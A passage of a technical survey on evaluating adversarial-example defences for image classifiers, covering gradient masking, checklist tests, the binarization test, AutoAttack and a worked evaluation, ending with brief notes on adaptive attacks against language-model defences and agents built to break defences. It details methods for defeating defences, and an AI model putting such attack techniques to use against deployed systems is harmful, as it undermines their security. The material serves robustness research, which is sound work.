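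Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, use the conversion from classifier to detector to build a defence. In their setting, the defender sees the unlabelled and possibly attacked test images before choosing a model. They prove that, for the same data, adding rejection triples the perturbation budget that a guarantee can cover, although their theoretical method may fail to find a suitable model. Their practical version had 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Tramèr's theorem assumes a fixed detector, so it does not directly cover a model that changes with the test images.

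### Certified detectors

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on particular images, so its robust accuracy does not depend on the strength of the attack used to test it. Tramèr compared a certified classifier from 2020 with a certified detector that Fatemeh Sheikholeslami and colleagues published in 2021. The classifier had 39% certified accuracy at 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. When he doubled both budgets, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

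The close match supports the factor of two, though it involves only one pair of defences. It is weaker evidence about the role of computation, because extra computation helps with certification. Given enough time, a designer could certify any robust classifier by checking every permitted change to an image.

In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to turn a classifier into a certified detector with less computation. Like CLEVER, their method relies on the margin between the top two classes and on K, the most that margin can change per unit of distance. An image pushed across a class boundary by a change of at most ε has a margin of at most K·ε, so the detector rejects every image with a margin that small. K is too hard to calculate for ordinary networks, so they estimate it near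 each image, and the proof covers only images for which the estimate is high enough.

On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, one of their detectors wrongly rejected 93.6% of ordinary images with a standard network. With an adversarially trained network, which has larger margins, it rejected 32.2% and still caught at least 99% of successful attacks. Even if the detector caught every attack, robust accuracy with detection would be at most 6.4% for the standard network and 67.8% for the adversarially trained one.

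## How well the tests for gradient masking work

Few defences come with a proof of robustness like those for certified detectors. When an attack on any other defence fails, the evaluator must work out whether the defence is strong or its gradients are misleading. Researchers have proposed several tests for this, and some have checked how reliable the tests are.

### Five warning signs

When they re-evaluated the ICLR defences in 2018, Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that suggest masked gradients:

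1. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack should be stronger, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck in its search.
2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones. As with Papernot and colleagues' digit classifiers, the white-box attack must be missing something.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100% of the time. Such an attack could turn the image into anything at all, so no classifier should resist it.
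4. Random search finds adversarial examples when gradient attacks don't. If 100,000 or so random points within the budget include an adversarial example, a useful gradient should have led to one.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. It permits every change that a smaller budget does, along with many others.

Several defences already described show one of these signs. Transferred examples fooled thermometer encoding more often than direct attacks did, an unlimited attack on Defense-GAN nearly always failed, and attacks on RADAR became less successful as the budget grew.

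A sign of masking means that the attack is weaker than it should be, but an attack may also be weak when no sign appears, because the signs compare attacks with one another and not with the true robust accuracy. Suppose a network's robust accuracy is 5%, but its measured accuracy is 80% under transferred examples, 70% under FGSM, 60% under PGD, 40% under PGD with twice the budget and 0% under unlimited PGD. These results are in the expected order, so they show no sign of masking, yet the 60% measured under PGD is 55 points too high.

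Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but designers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) used three of the checks to argue that its method did not rely on masking. Part of its evidence was 81.6% to 91.5% accuracy on examples transferred from other networks, but these can also fail because the networks are too different. Even Boenisch and colleagues, who exposed masking in privately trained networks, list the normal order of attacks as a sign of sound gradients.

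### Defences that pass the checklist

Popovic and colleagues tested the checklist on parametric noise injection, a defence that Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues proposed in 2019. It adds random noise inside the network:

ṽ = v + α · η

Here v is a weight or the output of a unit, η is a random number and α sets the strength of the noise. The network learns α during adversarial training. Rakin and colleagues had reported that none of the five signs appeared.

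Popovic and colleagues trained networks with this noise on ImageNet photographs and attacked them with ten-step PGD, with and without EOT. These are some of their results for 100 classes and a budget of 4/255:

| Network | Ordinary images | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | not needed |
| Noise in the weights, one α per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Noise in the weights, one α per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
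| Noise in the layers' outputs, one α per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise appeared to add between 4 and 12 points. When the attack averaged over 25 random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), the noisy networks were less robust than the plain one. This reversal occurred in all 16 versions tested, across two network designs and two perturbation budgets. EOT had to be combined with an iterative attack to show the reversal in every version. With EOT and single-step FGSM, seven of the 16 still looked more robust than the plain network.

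The noise probably escapes the checklist because it weakens every attack without stopping any. PGD still outperforms a single-step attack, an unlimited attack still succeeds, and the noise also weakens black-box attacks, so the attacks keep their usual order of strength. However, Popovic and colleagues relied on Rakin's report for the checklist and did not run it on their own networks. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but accept that it would still miss some cases.

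Defences without randomness can also escape detection by these tests. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran a range of attacks on 25 CIFAR-10 networks, including one trained with Feature Scatter, a form of adversarial training by Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang. At 8/255, its accuracy was 71.5% under the one-step attack FGSM and 67.5% under the iterative attack PGD. Unlimited PGD reduced accuracy to 0%. SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the slope of the loss by comparing the network's outputs at random nearby points, was only half a point stronger than PGD, at 67.0%. But AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.0%.

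Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 lowered Feature Scatter's accuracy under PGD by only 6 points, a hint that it was masking its gradients. The same change lowered accuracy by 26 points for a network by Yair Carmon and colleagues that did not mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues had asked for a significant rise in the attack's success, but a designer who checked only for some rise would have found one.

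### A gradient-free check on kernel machines

Comparing attacks with and without gradients can still expose masking that nobody suspected. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, used SPSA to check classifiers that work quite differently from neural networks. A kernel machine scores an image x by how similar it is to each training image xᵢ:

f(x) = sum of αᵢ · K(x, xᵢ) over the training images

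K measures similarity and the αᵢ are learned weights. Computing the sum is slow with many training images, so a random feature classifier approximates it with waves of randomly chosen frequencies.

SPSA did less damage than gradient attacks, as is normal, when the random features approximated a Gaussian kernel. But when the features approximated a Laplacian kernel, SPSA reduced accuracy far more than gradient attacks had. One of the Laplacian classifiers had seemed robust to gradient attacks even at very large budgets.

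Yadav and colleagues blame the frequencies. The Laplacian version draws them from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often than a Gaussian does. A one-dimensional example shows how a high frequency can spoil a gradient. Take the score

x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

The wave never changes the score by more than 0.01, but the slope is 1 + 10 · cos(1000x), which has the wrong sign at about 47% of points. Between two points 0.1 apart, the score rises by 0.08 to 0.12, so comparing them always gives the right direction. SPSA also compares scores at separate points, which helps make it less sensitive to such small, fast waves.

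Yadav and colleagues found no masking in their other kernel models, and concluded that kernel machines are naturally more robust than neural networks. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, one kernel model without adversarial training kept 73.4% accuracy at a budget of 40/255, while an adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0%. This result is surprising, and the evidence against masking is weaker than it should be. The evidence is that SPSA did no better than gradient attacks, but this was also nearly true for Feature Scatter. All the attacks on images used cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes when outputs saturate. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks developed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, though they think this is unlikely.

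### Planting an adversarial example

All these comparisons suffer from the same problem, which is that nobody knows how many adversarial examples there are to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, get round it with a binarization test. They alter the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. For each test image x, the procedure is:

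1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last, and leave their parameters alone.
2. Draw random altered versions of x. Some are inner points, well within the budget ε, and the others are boundary points, at a distance of exactly ε.
3. Pass x and all the altered versions through the remaining layers and record the outputs.
4. Train a new last layer with only two classes, which puts x and the inner points in one class and the boundary points in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
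5. Run the original attack on the new network, starting from x, with the same budget and settings.

Every boundary point is now an adversarial example for x. If the attack finds none, it can't be because the network is robust. The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%.

They also scale the new layer's logits to the same range as the old ones. Otherwise, on a defence such as defensive distillation, a new layer with small logits would remove the masking and let a poor attack pass the test.

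The test is useful only if its difficulty is about right. To measure the difficulty, they also try random points, roughly as many as the attack uses. If random search often succeeds, the test is too easy. Training with more inner points makes the test harder, and using more boundary points makes it easier. They advise starting with a hard version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that random search does much worse. On a defence by Aamir Mustafa and colleagues, they compared three attacks, which had reduced the defence's accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test became harder, the two weaker attacks began to miss the planted examples, while the strongest still found one every time.

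For a defence with a detector, the attack has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the designer redraws any boundary point that the detector rejects, so every planted example gets the other label and is accepted by the detector. But the detector was built for the original classification task and may rarely reject anything in the new one, in which case an attack that ignores the detector could pass. The inverted version therefore uses only boundary points that the detector rejects, and the attack has to both change the label and trigger the detector. An attack that ignores the detector cannot aim for acceptance in one version and rejection in the other.

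### Results of the binarization test

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, three of which used detectors. Eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the defences whose evaluations failed, and the other two failures led to new breaks.

Anindya Sarkar and colleagues evaluated their defence with an attack that found a planted example for only 4% of images. Their evaluation code let the network's batch normalisation statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing PGD from 20 steps to 75 raised the test score to 100% and lowered the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. Yang and colleagues had tested a detector with an attack aimed only at the classifier. That attack scored 26% on the regular version of the test and 63% on the inverted version. An attack on both the classifier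 and the detector scored 99% and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two faulty evaluations passed the binarization test. In one, by Sanchari Sen and colleagues, the attack worked but used the wrong labels. It tried to move each image away from the label the network predicted instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't detect this because the new network labels every starting image correctly, which makes the predicted and correct labels the same. In the other, of Feature Scatter, random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder, though they suspect that many more inner points would have made it so.

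The test can also fail an attack that is good enough. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences scored below 95%, including Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on the honeypot defence. Zimmermann and colleagues take that attack's score as a hint that an even stronger one exists. But in Bryniarski and colleagues' own tests, the attack succeeded on every image at a 5% false positive rate, so the planted examples may have been harder to find than the real ones.

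The unit test that Zhang and colleagues ran on Ensemble everything everywhere was a version of this one. Before anyone had built a stronger attack, the original attack's score of 60% showed that the evaluation could not be trusted.

A pass proves much less than a failure does, because it shows only that the attack can find planted examples in a network that shares most of its layers with the defence. The defence's real adversarial examples may be rarer or harder to find using gradients, and replacing the last layer may remove some of the masking. All 13 defences were also weak, so the results don't show how a sound evaluation of a strong defence would do on the test. The test has to be adapted for defences that don't end in an ordinary linear layer, and this may be impossible for some, such as classifiers based on generative models.

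### Indicators of attack failure

Another approach is to watch the attack as it runs. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six faults, each with an automatic check and a repair.

| Fault | What the check looks for | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes sharply between the image and points very close to it | EOT |
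| Discarded success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that is not one | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The loss was still improving at the end | More steps or a different step size |
| Wrong network | The image fools the network under attack but not the full defence | Include every component in the attack |
| Dead end | An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails | Change the loss function |

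Checking whether an attack was run on the right network would catch many of the tests in which nobody attacked the final network. Another surprisingly common bug was attack code that discarded its own successes. Pintor and colleagues found this bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks.

The check for unstable loss draws 100 points within an L2 distance of 0.001 of the image and calculates

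V = average of |L(x) − L(xᵢ)| ÷ |L(x)|

The test flags the image if V is at least 10%. The check for an unfinished search divides the improvement in the best loss over the last ten steps by the total improvement, and flags any result of 1% or more. If the loss fell from 5 to 1 during the attack, and 0.2 of that fall came in the last ten steps, the result is 0.2 ÷ 4 = 5%, so the attack should continue.

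Pintor and colleagues tried the checks on the faulty original evaluations of seven defences, using 100 images for each. Every evaluation failed at least one check. Repairing the attacks lowered accuracy from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation, from 75% to 3% for a detector called deep neural rejection, and from 67% to 9% for k-WTA, which makes the loss surface very jagged. Two checks still flagged the repaired attack on k-WTA, so its true accuracy is probably below 9%. No check flagged PGD on an undefended network or on an adversarially trained one.

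The results for six other published models were less clear. An unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images for each model, and Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable. For one of the six, the defence by Carmon and colleagues, the attack failed on three or four images. Yet in Gomes's tests, unlimited PGD fooled Carmon's network on every image. The unreliable rating may therefore reflect how Pintor and colleagues ran their attack more than any fault in the network. They also measured accuracies of 55% and 59% for this defence, close to the 57% that Gomes measured with AutoAttack.

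Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has no bugs. An attack that passes every check may still be missing adversarial examples for a reason the checks don't cover.

### Plots of the loss

An evaluator can also look at the loss directly. To draw a loss surface around an image x, the evaluator picks two directions, d₁ and d₂, and computes the loss at

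x + a · d₁ + b · d₂

for many values of a and b. For their plots of Ensemble everything everywhere, Zhang and colleagues pointed d₁ towards an adversarial example and chose d₂ at random, at right angles to it. Comparing the plots with and without the defence's randomness helped them to trace the spikes to it.

Gomes used a simpler plot, which showed the loss along the direction of the gradient. The loss rose quickly and stayed high for an undefended network, and rose much less for a robust one. For networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply close to the image and then fell again, which explains why a single large step failed.

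These plots explain failures well but are poor at ruling them out. A surface plot covers only two of the 3,072 directions for a CIFAR-10 image, and the loss may look quite different along the others. A flat plot is also ambiguous. The network may be robust, or its outputs may have saturated and the computer rounded the loss to zero.

### Measuring masking with a single number

Gomes wanted to measure how severely a network masks its gradients, so that evaluators could compare networks without designing an attack for each. One of the most successful of the five measures was the cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD produce, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A low value means that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to where PGD's longer search ends up.

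| CIFAR-10 network | Similarity | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples | 0.72 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% |
| Trained with clipped gradients | 0.12 | 54.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Trained on FGSM examples, after catastrophic overfitting | 0.07 | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No defence | 0.06 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last three columns give accuracy at 8/255. The measure singles out Feature Scatter, which comparing the order of the attacks barely did. The other published defences without signs of masking scored between 0.65 and 0.77. But the undefended network scored lowest, even though PGD fools it every time, so a low score can't distinguish a network whose adversarial examples are hard to find from one with no defence.

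Gomes judged the measures partly by how well they tracked the gap between accuracy under FGSM and under stronger attacks. A measure that compares FGSM with PGD will naturally do well by this standard. If a defence disrupted both attacks in the same way, their perturbations would agree and the score would be high. Gomes also notes that the values depend on the network's design, so each design needs a robust network for comparison, and that the measures are based on intuition and experiment, not theory.

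Another of Gomes's preferred measures was how consistently PGD moves in the same direction from step to step. The 2026 study *Geometry Is Not Robustness* gives a reason to be cautious about such measures. It recorded every step of 20-step PGD on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Early in the attack, the average similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the first network and 0.198 for the second. Yet under PGD with a budget of 0.2, the second network had 68.24% accuracy and the first had 8.35%.

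Unsteady gradients therefore coincided with much higher measured robustness. The study concludes that robustness does not require steady gradients, but it measured robustness only with PGD. Without a gradient-free attack or AutoAttack, it can't rule out that the second network's gradients were partly masked.

The study also found that the average loss rose in nearly the same way for both networks, and argues that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. However, the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, at which the networks had similar accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar curves are unsurprising. The number of attack steps needed to change the label best distinguished the two networks. But an image survives all 20 steps whenever that run of PGD fails, so a network with masked gradients would also do well on this measure.

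### Gradients that people can interpret

The gradients of robust networks often show recognisable features. If an attack alters a picture to make a robust network classify it as a cat, the changes may look like ears or fur, whereas on an ordinary network they look like noise. Some papers, including Ensemble everything everywhere, have taken recognisable changes as evidence of robustness.

A linear classifier shows why a recognisable gradient doesn't imply robustness. Suppose its weights are the average picture of a 3 minus the average picture of a 7, and it answers "3" when the weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant is positive. The gradient of this score is the same for every image, and a person can easily recognise the digits in it. The gradient shows which pixel changes affect the score, but not how small a change can flip the label, because changing the constant can move the class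 boundary closer to any given image without altering the gradient.

Ensemble everything everywhere confirms this in practice, since its gradients were useful over long distances but badly masked within the perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues point to ME-Net as another, earlier defence that had interpretable gradients but low robustness against adaptive attacks.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, turn the resemblance between image and gradient into a score called structural gradient alignment. They compute the gradient for one image, keep only the signs of its entries, and find the edges in both the image and the gradient. One version of the score measures how far the two sets of edges overlap:

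overlap = 2 × (edge pixels in both) ÷ (edge pixels in the image + edge pixels in the gradient)

If each has 100 edge pixels and 30 coincide, the overlap is 0.3. The score is the average over about ten photographs, which need no labels and can come from any public collection. Scoring 14 image classifiers took 18 seconds, while running AutoAttack on one of them with 1,000 images took 5.4 hours.

Wang and colleagues tested the score on 38 systems, including models that answer questions about pictures. They compared pairs of systems within each group, and the score matched 50-step PGD on which was more robust in 83.72% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. Agreement was around 96% for one group of classifiers and 73% for the question-answering models. Shuffling the positions of the gradient's entries lowered average agreement to 62%, so the arrangement of the entries contains information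 about robustness.

The result also depends on how the evaluator sets up the score. An evaluator who already knew the PGD ranking could have reached 97.82% agreement with it by choosing the best of the 4,608 combinations of settings. PGD ranked one vision-language model first of seven, but the score usually ranked it fifth, and this disagreement persisted whichever photographs the evaluator used.

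None of this tests whether the score can detect masking. The reference rankings come from PGD and AutoAttack, so if masking had made those attacks overestimate robustness, a score that agreed with them would be wrong too. CLEVER agreed with the PGD rankings of the classifiers 81.3% of the time, even though a simple staircase function defeats it. Wang and colleagues suggest that raising a model's alignment score might also make the model more robust, but Ensemble everything everywhere and ME-Net had interpretable gradients without much robustness. Wang and colleagues recommend the score for deciding which models to attack first, and do not offer it as a replacement for attacks.

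## What reviews of published evaluations recommend

A diagnostic test can show that an attack is too weak, but researchers still have to design a stronger one. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from the three leading machine-learning conferences and found a stronger attack for every one, although most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks. They chose the defences to cover a variety of ideas rather than at random, but they reported the result for each.

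### Why the designers' adaptive attacks fell short

The stronger attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' designers had used. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to the new one.

Some attacks stopped too early. Tianyu Pang and colleagues trained several networks as an ensemble, with a loss that encouraged them to disagree about the wrong classes. They reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.01. Their PGD attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel starting at its original value could reach the edge of the permitted region only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues started from the designers' evaluation code and strengthened the attack in stages.

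| Change, added to those above it | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeated runs of that attack | 0% |

A different kind of attack starts from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies, then moves along the class boundary towards the original image. Pang and colleagues had used several attacks, but three were closely related, so if one failed the others probably would too.

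More steps would not have fixed the attack on a detector by Kevin Roth and colleagues, because its loss function was wrong. The detector adds random noise to an image and checks how the logits change. If y is the predicted class and i is another class, it measures

average over noise of [ z(x + noise)ᵢ − z(x + noise)ᵧ ] + [ z(x)ᵧ − z(x)ᵢ ]

and rejects the image if the total is too high. The first part is high when noise tends to overturn the label, and the second is high when the network is unusually confident. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the class boundary, where noise easily overturns the label. PGD makes the network far too confident. Roth and colleagues had tried averaging PGD over the noise, which lowers the first part but not the second, and their detector still caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255.

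Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image xₜ from another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

so that the altered image x′ would have the logits of an ordinary image. All the resulting images fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. This detector was one of the two whose claims had passed Tramèr's check against the best classifiers.

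If an adaptive attack does hardly any better than an oblivious one, the designer has probably adapted it badly. Another defence by Pang and colleagues mixed each input x with other images s,

mixed image = 0.6 · x + 0.4 · s

and averaged the logits over 15 mixtures. Its best version had 63.4% accuracy under an oblivious attack and about 57% under the designers' adaptive one, while the same network without mixing had 42.5%. The designers had made several adversarial images separately and averaged them at the end, but averaging failed attacks seldom produces a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues included the mixing in the attack and drew new images at every step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, so mixing had added at most 1.4 percentage points.

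Some of the thirteen defences kept part of their robustness. Xuwang Yin and colleagues had trained a separate detector for each class, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to hold. Its designers had tested it with an attack that raised the detector scores for all the wrong classes, but an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class that the classifier picks. Targeting one class at a time lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for another, both at a false positive rate of 5%. Doubling the steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

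### The 2019 guidance

A year earlier, Carlini and colleagues had published a checklist, and following it would have exposed several of these faults. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient", because some of the strongest defences do not satisfy every item and a useless defence could satisfy them all.

The reviews recommend that designers begin with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, nobody can disprove a claim of robustness. An attack must also stay within the threat model to count against the defence. If a designer claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, finding adversarial examples outside that limit may be useful research but does not break the defence. Any secret the designer keeps must be easy to replace and impossible to extract. Fresh random numbers for each input qualify, but a fixed vector added to every output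 doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

The attack should cover the whole system and use a loss function suited to it. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on FGSM alone, but some evaluators still rely heavily on it. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), for example, uses FGSM as its main gradient-based test of robustness.

To check whether an attack has converged, an evaluator doubles the number of steps and sees whether it succeeds more often. This check would have shown that Pang and colleagues' ten-step attack had not converged. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, white-box attacks generally need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need over 100,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues also suggest at least ten random starting points.

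The reviews recommend using at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that uses only the model's final label. Such attacks should rarely succeed on an image where a gradient attack fails. If one does succeed, the evaluator should examine that image to find out why. The comparison is less informative for randomised defences, because they can defeat gradient-free attacks too.

A plot of accuracy against the perturbation budget should extend to budgets where accuracy falls to the level of guessing. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into plain grey, so a classifier can only guess. But Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami reported nearly 40% accuracy at that budget for a defence based on error-correcting codes, and took the falling curve as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues removed some numerically unstable steps from the attack and improved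 its loss and search, which reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.

Designers should release their code and the exact trained model they tested. When Athalye and colleagues re-evaluated the ICLR defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. An evaluator who invents a new attack should also try it on a defence known to be weak, because the attack may not work on any defence.

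### Scoring each image by its worst result

If one attack breaks every odd-numbered image in a test set and another breaks every even-numbered one, each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, and their average is also 50%. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on a given image, so robust accuracy is 0%.

Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to combine the attacks image by image. If a correct label counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then

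robust accuracy ≤ average over images of the lowest result from any attack

An evaluator can't calculate the combined accuracy from the separate totals for each attack. If two attacks leave 60% and 50% accuracy, the combined figure could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how many inputs both attacks defeat. It is often close to the result of the strongest single attack, but the evaluator can't know that without checking.

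If the system has a detector, the evaluator can't combine a wrong label from one attack with an accepted image from another.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and evaluators don't have to tune it for each model. Two are versions of PGD that reduce the step size when progress stalls. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the label, and the fourth is Square Attack.

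One of the PGD versions uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid the problems caused by large logits:

loss = −(zᵧ − largest logit of any other class) ÷ (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For logits of 6, 4 and 1, with the first class correct, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −(6 − 4) ÷ (6 − 1) = −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 20 leaves the loss at −0.4, so the scaling that made FGSM fail on saturated networks doesn't affect it.

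RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models under the same budget and on the same images, so readers can compare defences whose designers would otherwise have used different attacks and settings. To keep the results meaningful, it excludes models that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop on each input. It also accepts results from stronger attacks, and ranks each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has validly measured.

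In an April 2026 copy of RobustBench, the CIFAR-10 list for the L-infinity budget of 8/255 has 98 defended models, and Bartoldson and colleagues' network ranks first with 73.71% robust accuracy. Bunzel noted in July that none of the models is from after 2024, so the list is missing Wu and colleagues' higher-scoring network.

The list gives a lower accuracy than AutoAttack found for 16 of the 98 models. The difference is under half a percentage point for 12 of them, but much larger for the other four, which have unusual components. One adds a neural ODE, a layer that solves a differential equation, to an existing network. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples transferred from the original network lowered this to 64.20%. The original network has 66.56%, so the added layer seems to have made it slightly less robust. For a k-WTA network, repeated runs of Square Attack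 and one other attack lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

These corrections can also change the ranking. MeanSparse, which alters the internal features of an already trained network, would rank first on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100 with its AutoAttack score of 44.78%. An attack using BPDA lowered that score to 42.25%, just below the current leader's 42.66%.

The CIFAR-10 list does not show whether AutoAttack is close to the best possible attack on the other 82 models or whether nobody has tried hard to break them.

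### What a fixed suite can't settle

A fixed suite of attacks is less reliable for a randomised defence because the number of random draws needed to estimate the gradient depends on the defence. Twenty draws may give a stable gradient for one model but mostly noise for another. Randomness in the defence can also disrupt Square Attack, as it did in Boytsov and colleagues' system.

Systems with several stages can need more than AutoAttack, which works on class logits and so ignores a detector's decision to reject an image. The evaluator has to write a loss that includes the detector. If a filter blocks gradients, the evaluator also needs a stand-in for the filter that lets them through.

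In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) describe a randomised defence that uses a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators with random starting states. They trained it without adversarial examples and measured 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the version of AutoAttack for randomised models with 20 draws per gradient. This is higher than any score on RobustBench, but they point out that RobustBench uses a different test.

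Habibi and colleagues compare their result of 76.63% with 71.29% for DiffPure under the same kind of test. But when Kassis and colleagues repaired the gradients, AutoAttack left DiffPure with only about 39% by majority vote, so a high score under this test can be badly misleading. Habibi and colleagues also tried PGD with up to 100 steps, Square Attack, and examples transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50. These are sensible checks, but none is designed for the oscillators, and a ResNet-50 is a poor substitute for such a different network. The 76.63% may be real, but it should be tested with an attack designed for this network before anyone relies on it.

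*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that some language-model defences, too, had been tested only against fixed attacks and failed against adaptive ones. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most security evaluations of AI agents still use a fixed attack and leave out the false positive rate.

### An evaluation worked through

A hypothetical system shows how these practices fit together. It has a pixel-rounding filter, a classifier and a detector. The attacker knows all the parameters, may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and succeeds if the system accepts an image and labels it wrongly. The evaluator has 1,000 test images.

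1. **Fix the false positive rate.** The evaluator sets the detector's threshold so that it rejects 5% of a separate set of ordinary images, and does not move it afterwards. On the test set, the system labels 930 unaltered images correctly, but the detector rejects 45 of these. That leaves 885 images to attack.

2. **Attack each part.** PGD gets no gradient through the rounding filter, so the evaluator uses BPDA with the identity as a stand-in. The classifier then mislabels almost every image. A separate attack on the detector can push its score below the threshold whenever the label doesn't matter. Both parts therefore have usable gradients. The detector still stops most of the mislabelled images, because the attack that produced them ignored it, and only 87 get through.

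3. **Attack all the parts together.** The evaluator runs selective steps and then orthogonal steps, since either may succeed where the other fails. Together with the earlier attack, they break 715 images.

4. **Run the diagnostics.** Doubling the number of steps breaks 30 more images, and doubling it again breaks only two, so the search has nearly converged. A gradient-free attack then breaks eight images that every gradient attack missed. In all eight, important pixel values lie close to a rounding threshold, where the identity is a poor stand-in. Replacing it with a steep ramp breaks another 40. The evaluator also confirms that an attack with no limit on the perturbation always succeeds and that the final attack passes the binarization test.

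5. **Check the saved images with a separate script.** The evaluator saves each successful image to a file. A script that shares no code with the attack reloads it, measures its distance from the original and runs the complete system. Twelve images no longer work, because saving them rounded their colours to steps of 1/255. The same script would catch images over the budget, like those produced by the bug in the first attack on Ensemble everything everywhere.

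| Attacks so far | Images not broken | Robust accuracy with detection, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 885 | 88.5% |
| Filter and classifier only | 798 | 79.8% |
| All parts, selective steps | 260 | 26.0% |
| All parts, orthogonal steps | 170 | 17.0% |
| Four times as many steps | 138 | 13.8% |
| Gradient-free attack | 130 | 13.0% |
| Better stand-in for the filter | 90 | 9.0% |
| After the separate check | 102 | 10.2% |

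A designer who stopped after the second row would have reported 79.8%. The evaluator reports at most 10.2%, along with the false positive rate, the accuracy on ordinary images and the settings of every attack. The evaluator also publishes the saved images so that others can check them.

### Automated evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences they studied. Their conclusion was true of fixed programs, but an AI agent can read a paper, inspect the code and write an attack for that defence.

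*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents can attack adversarial defences. Each agent receives the paper and code for a defence and has to produce adversarial images. The score depends only on how many of those images the defence still classifies correctly.

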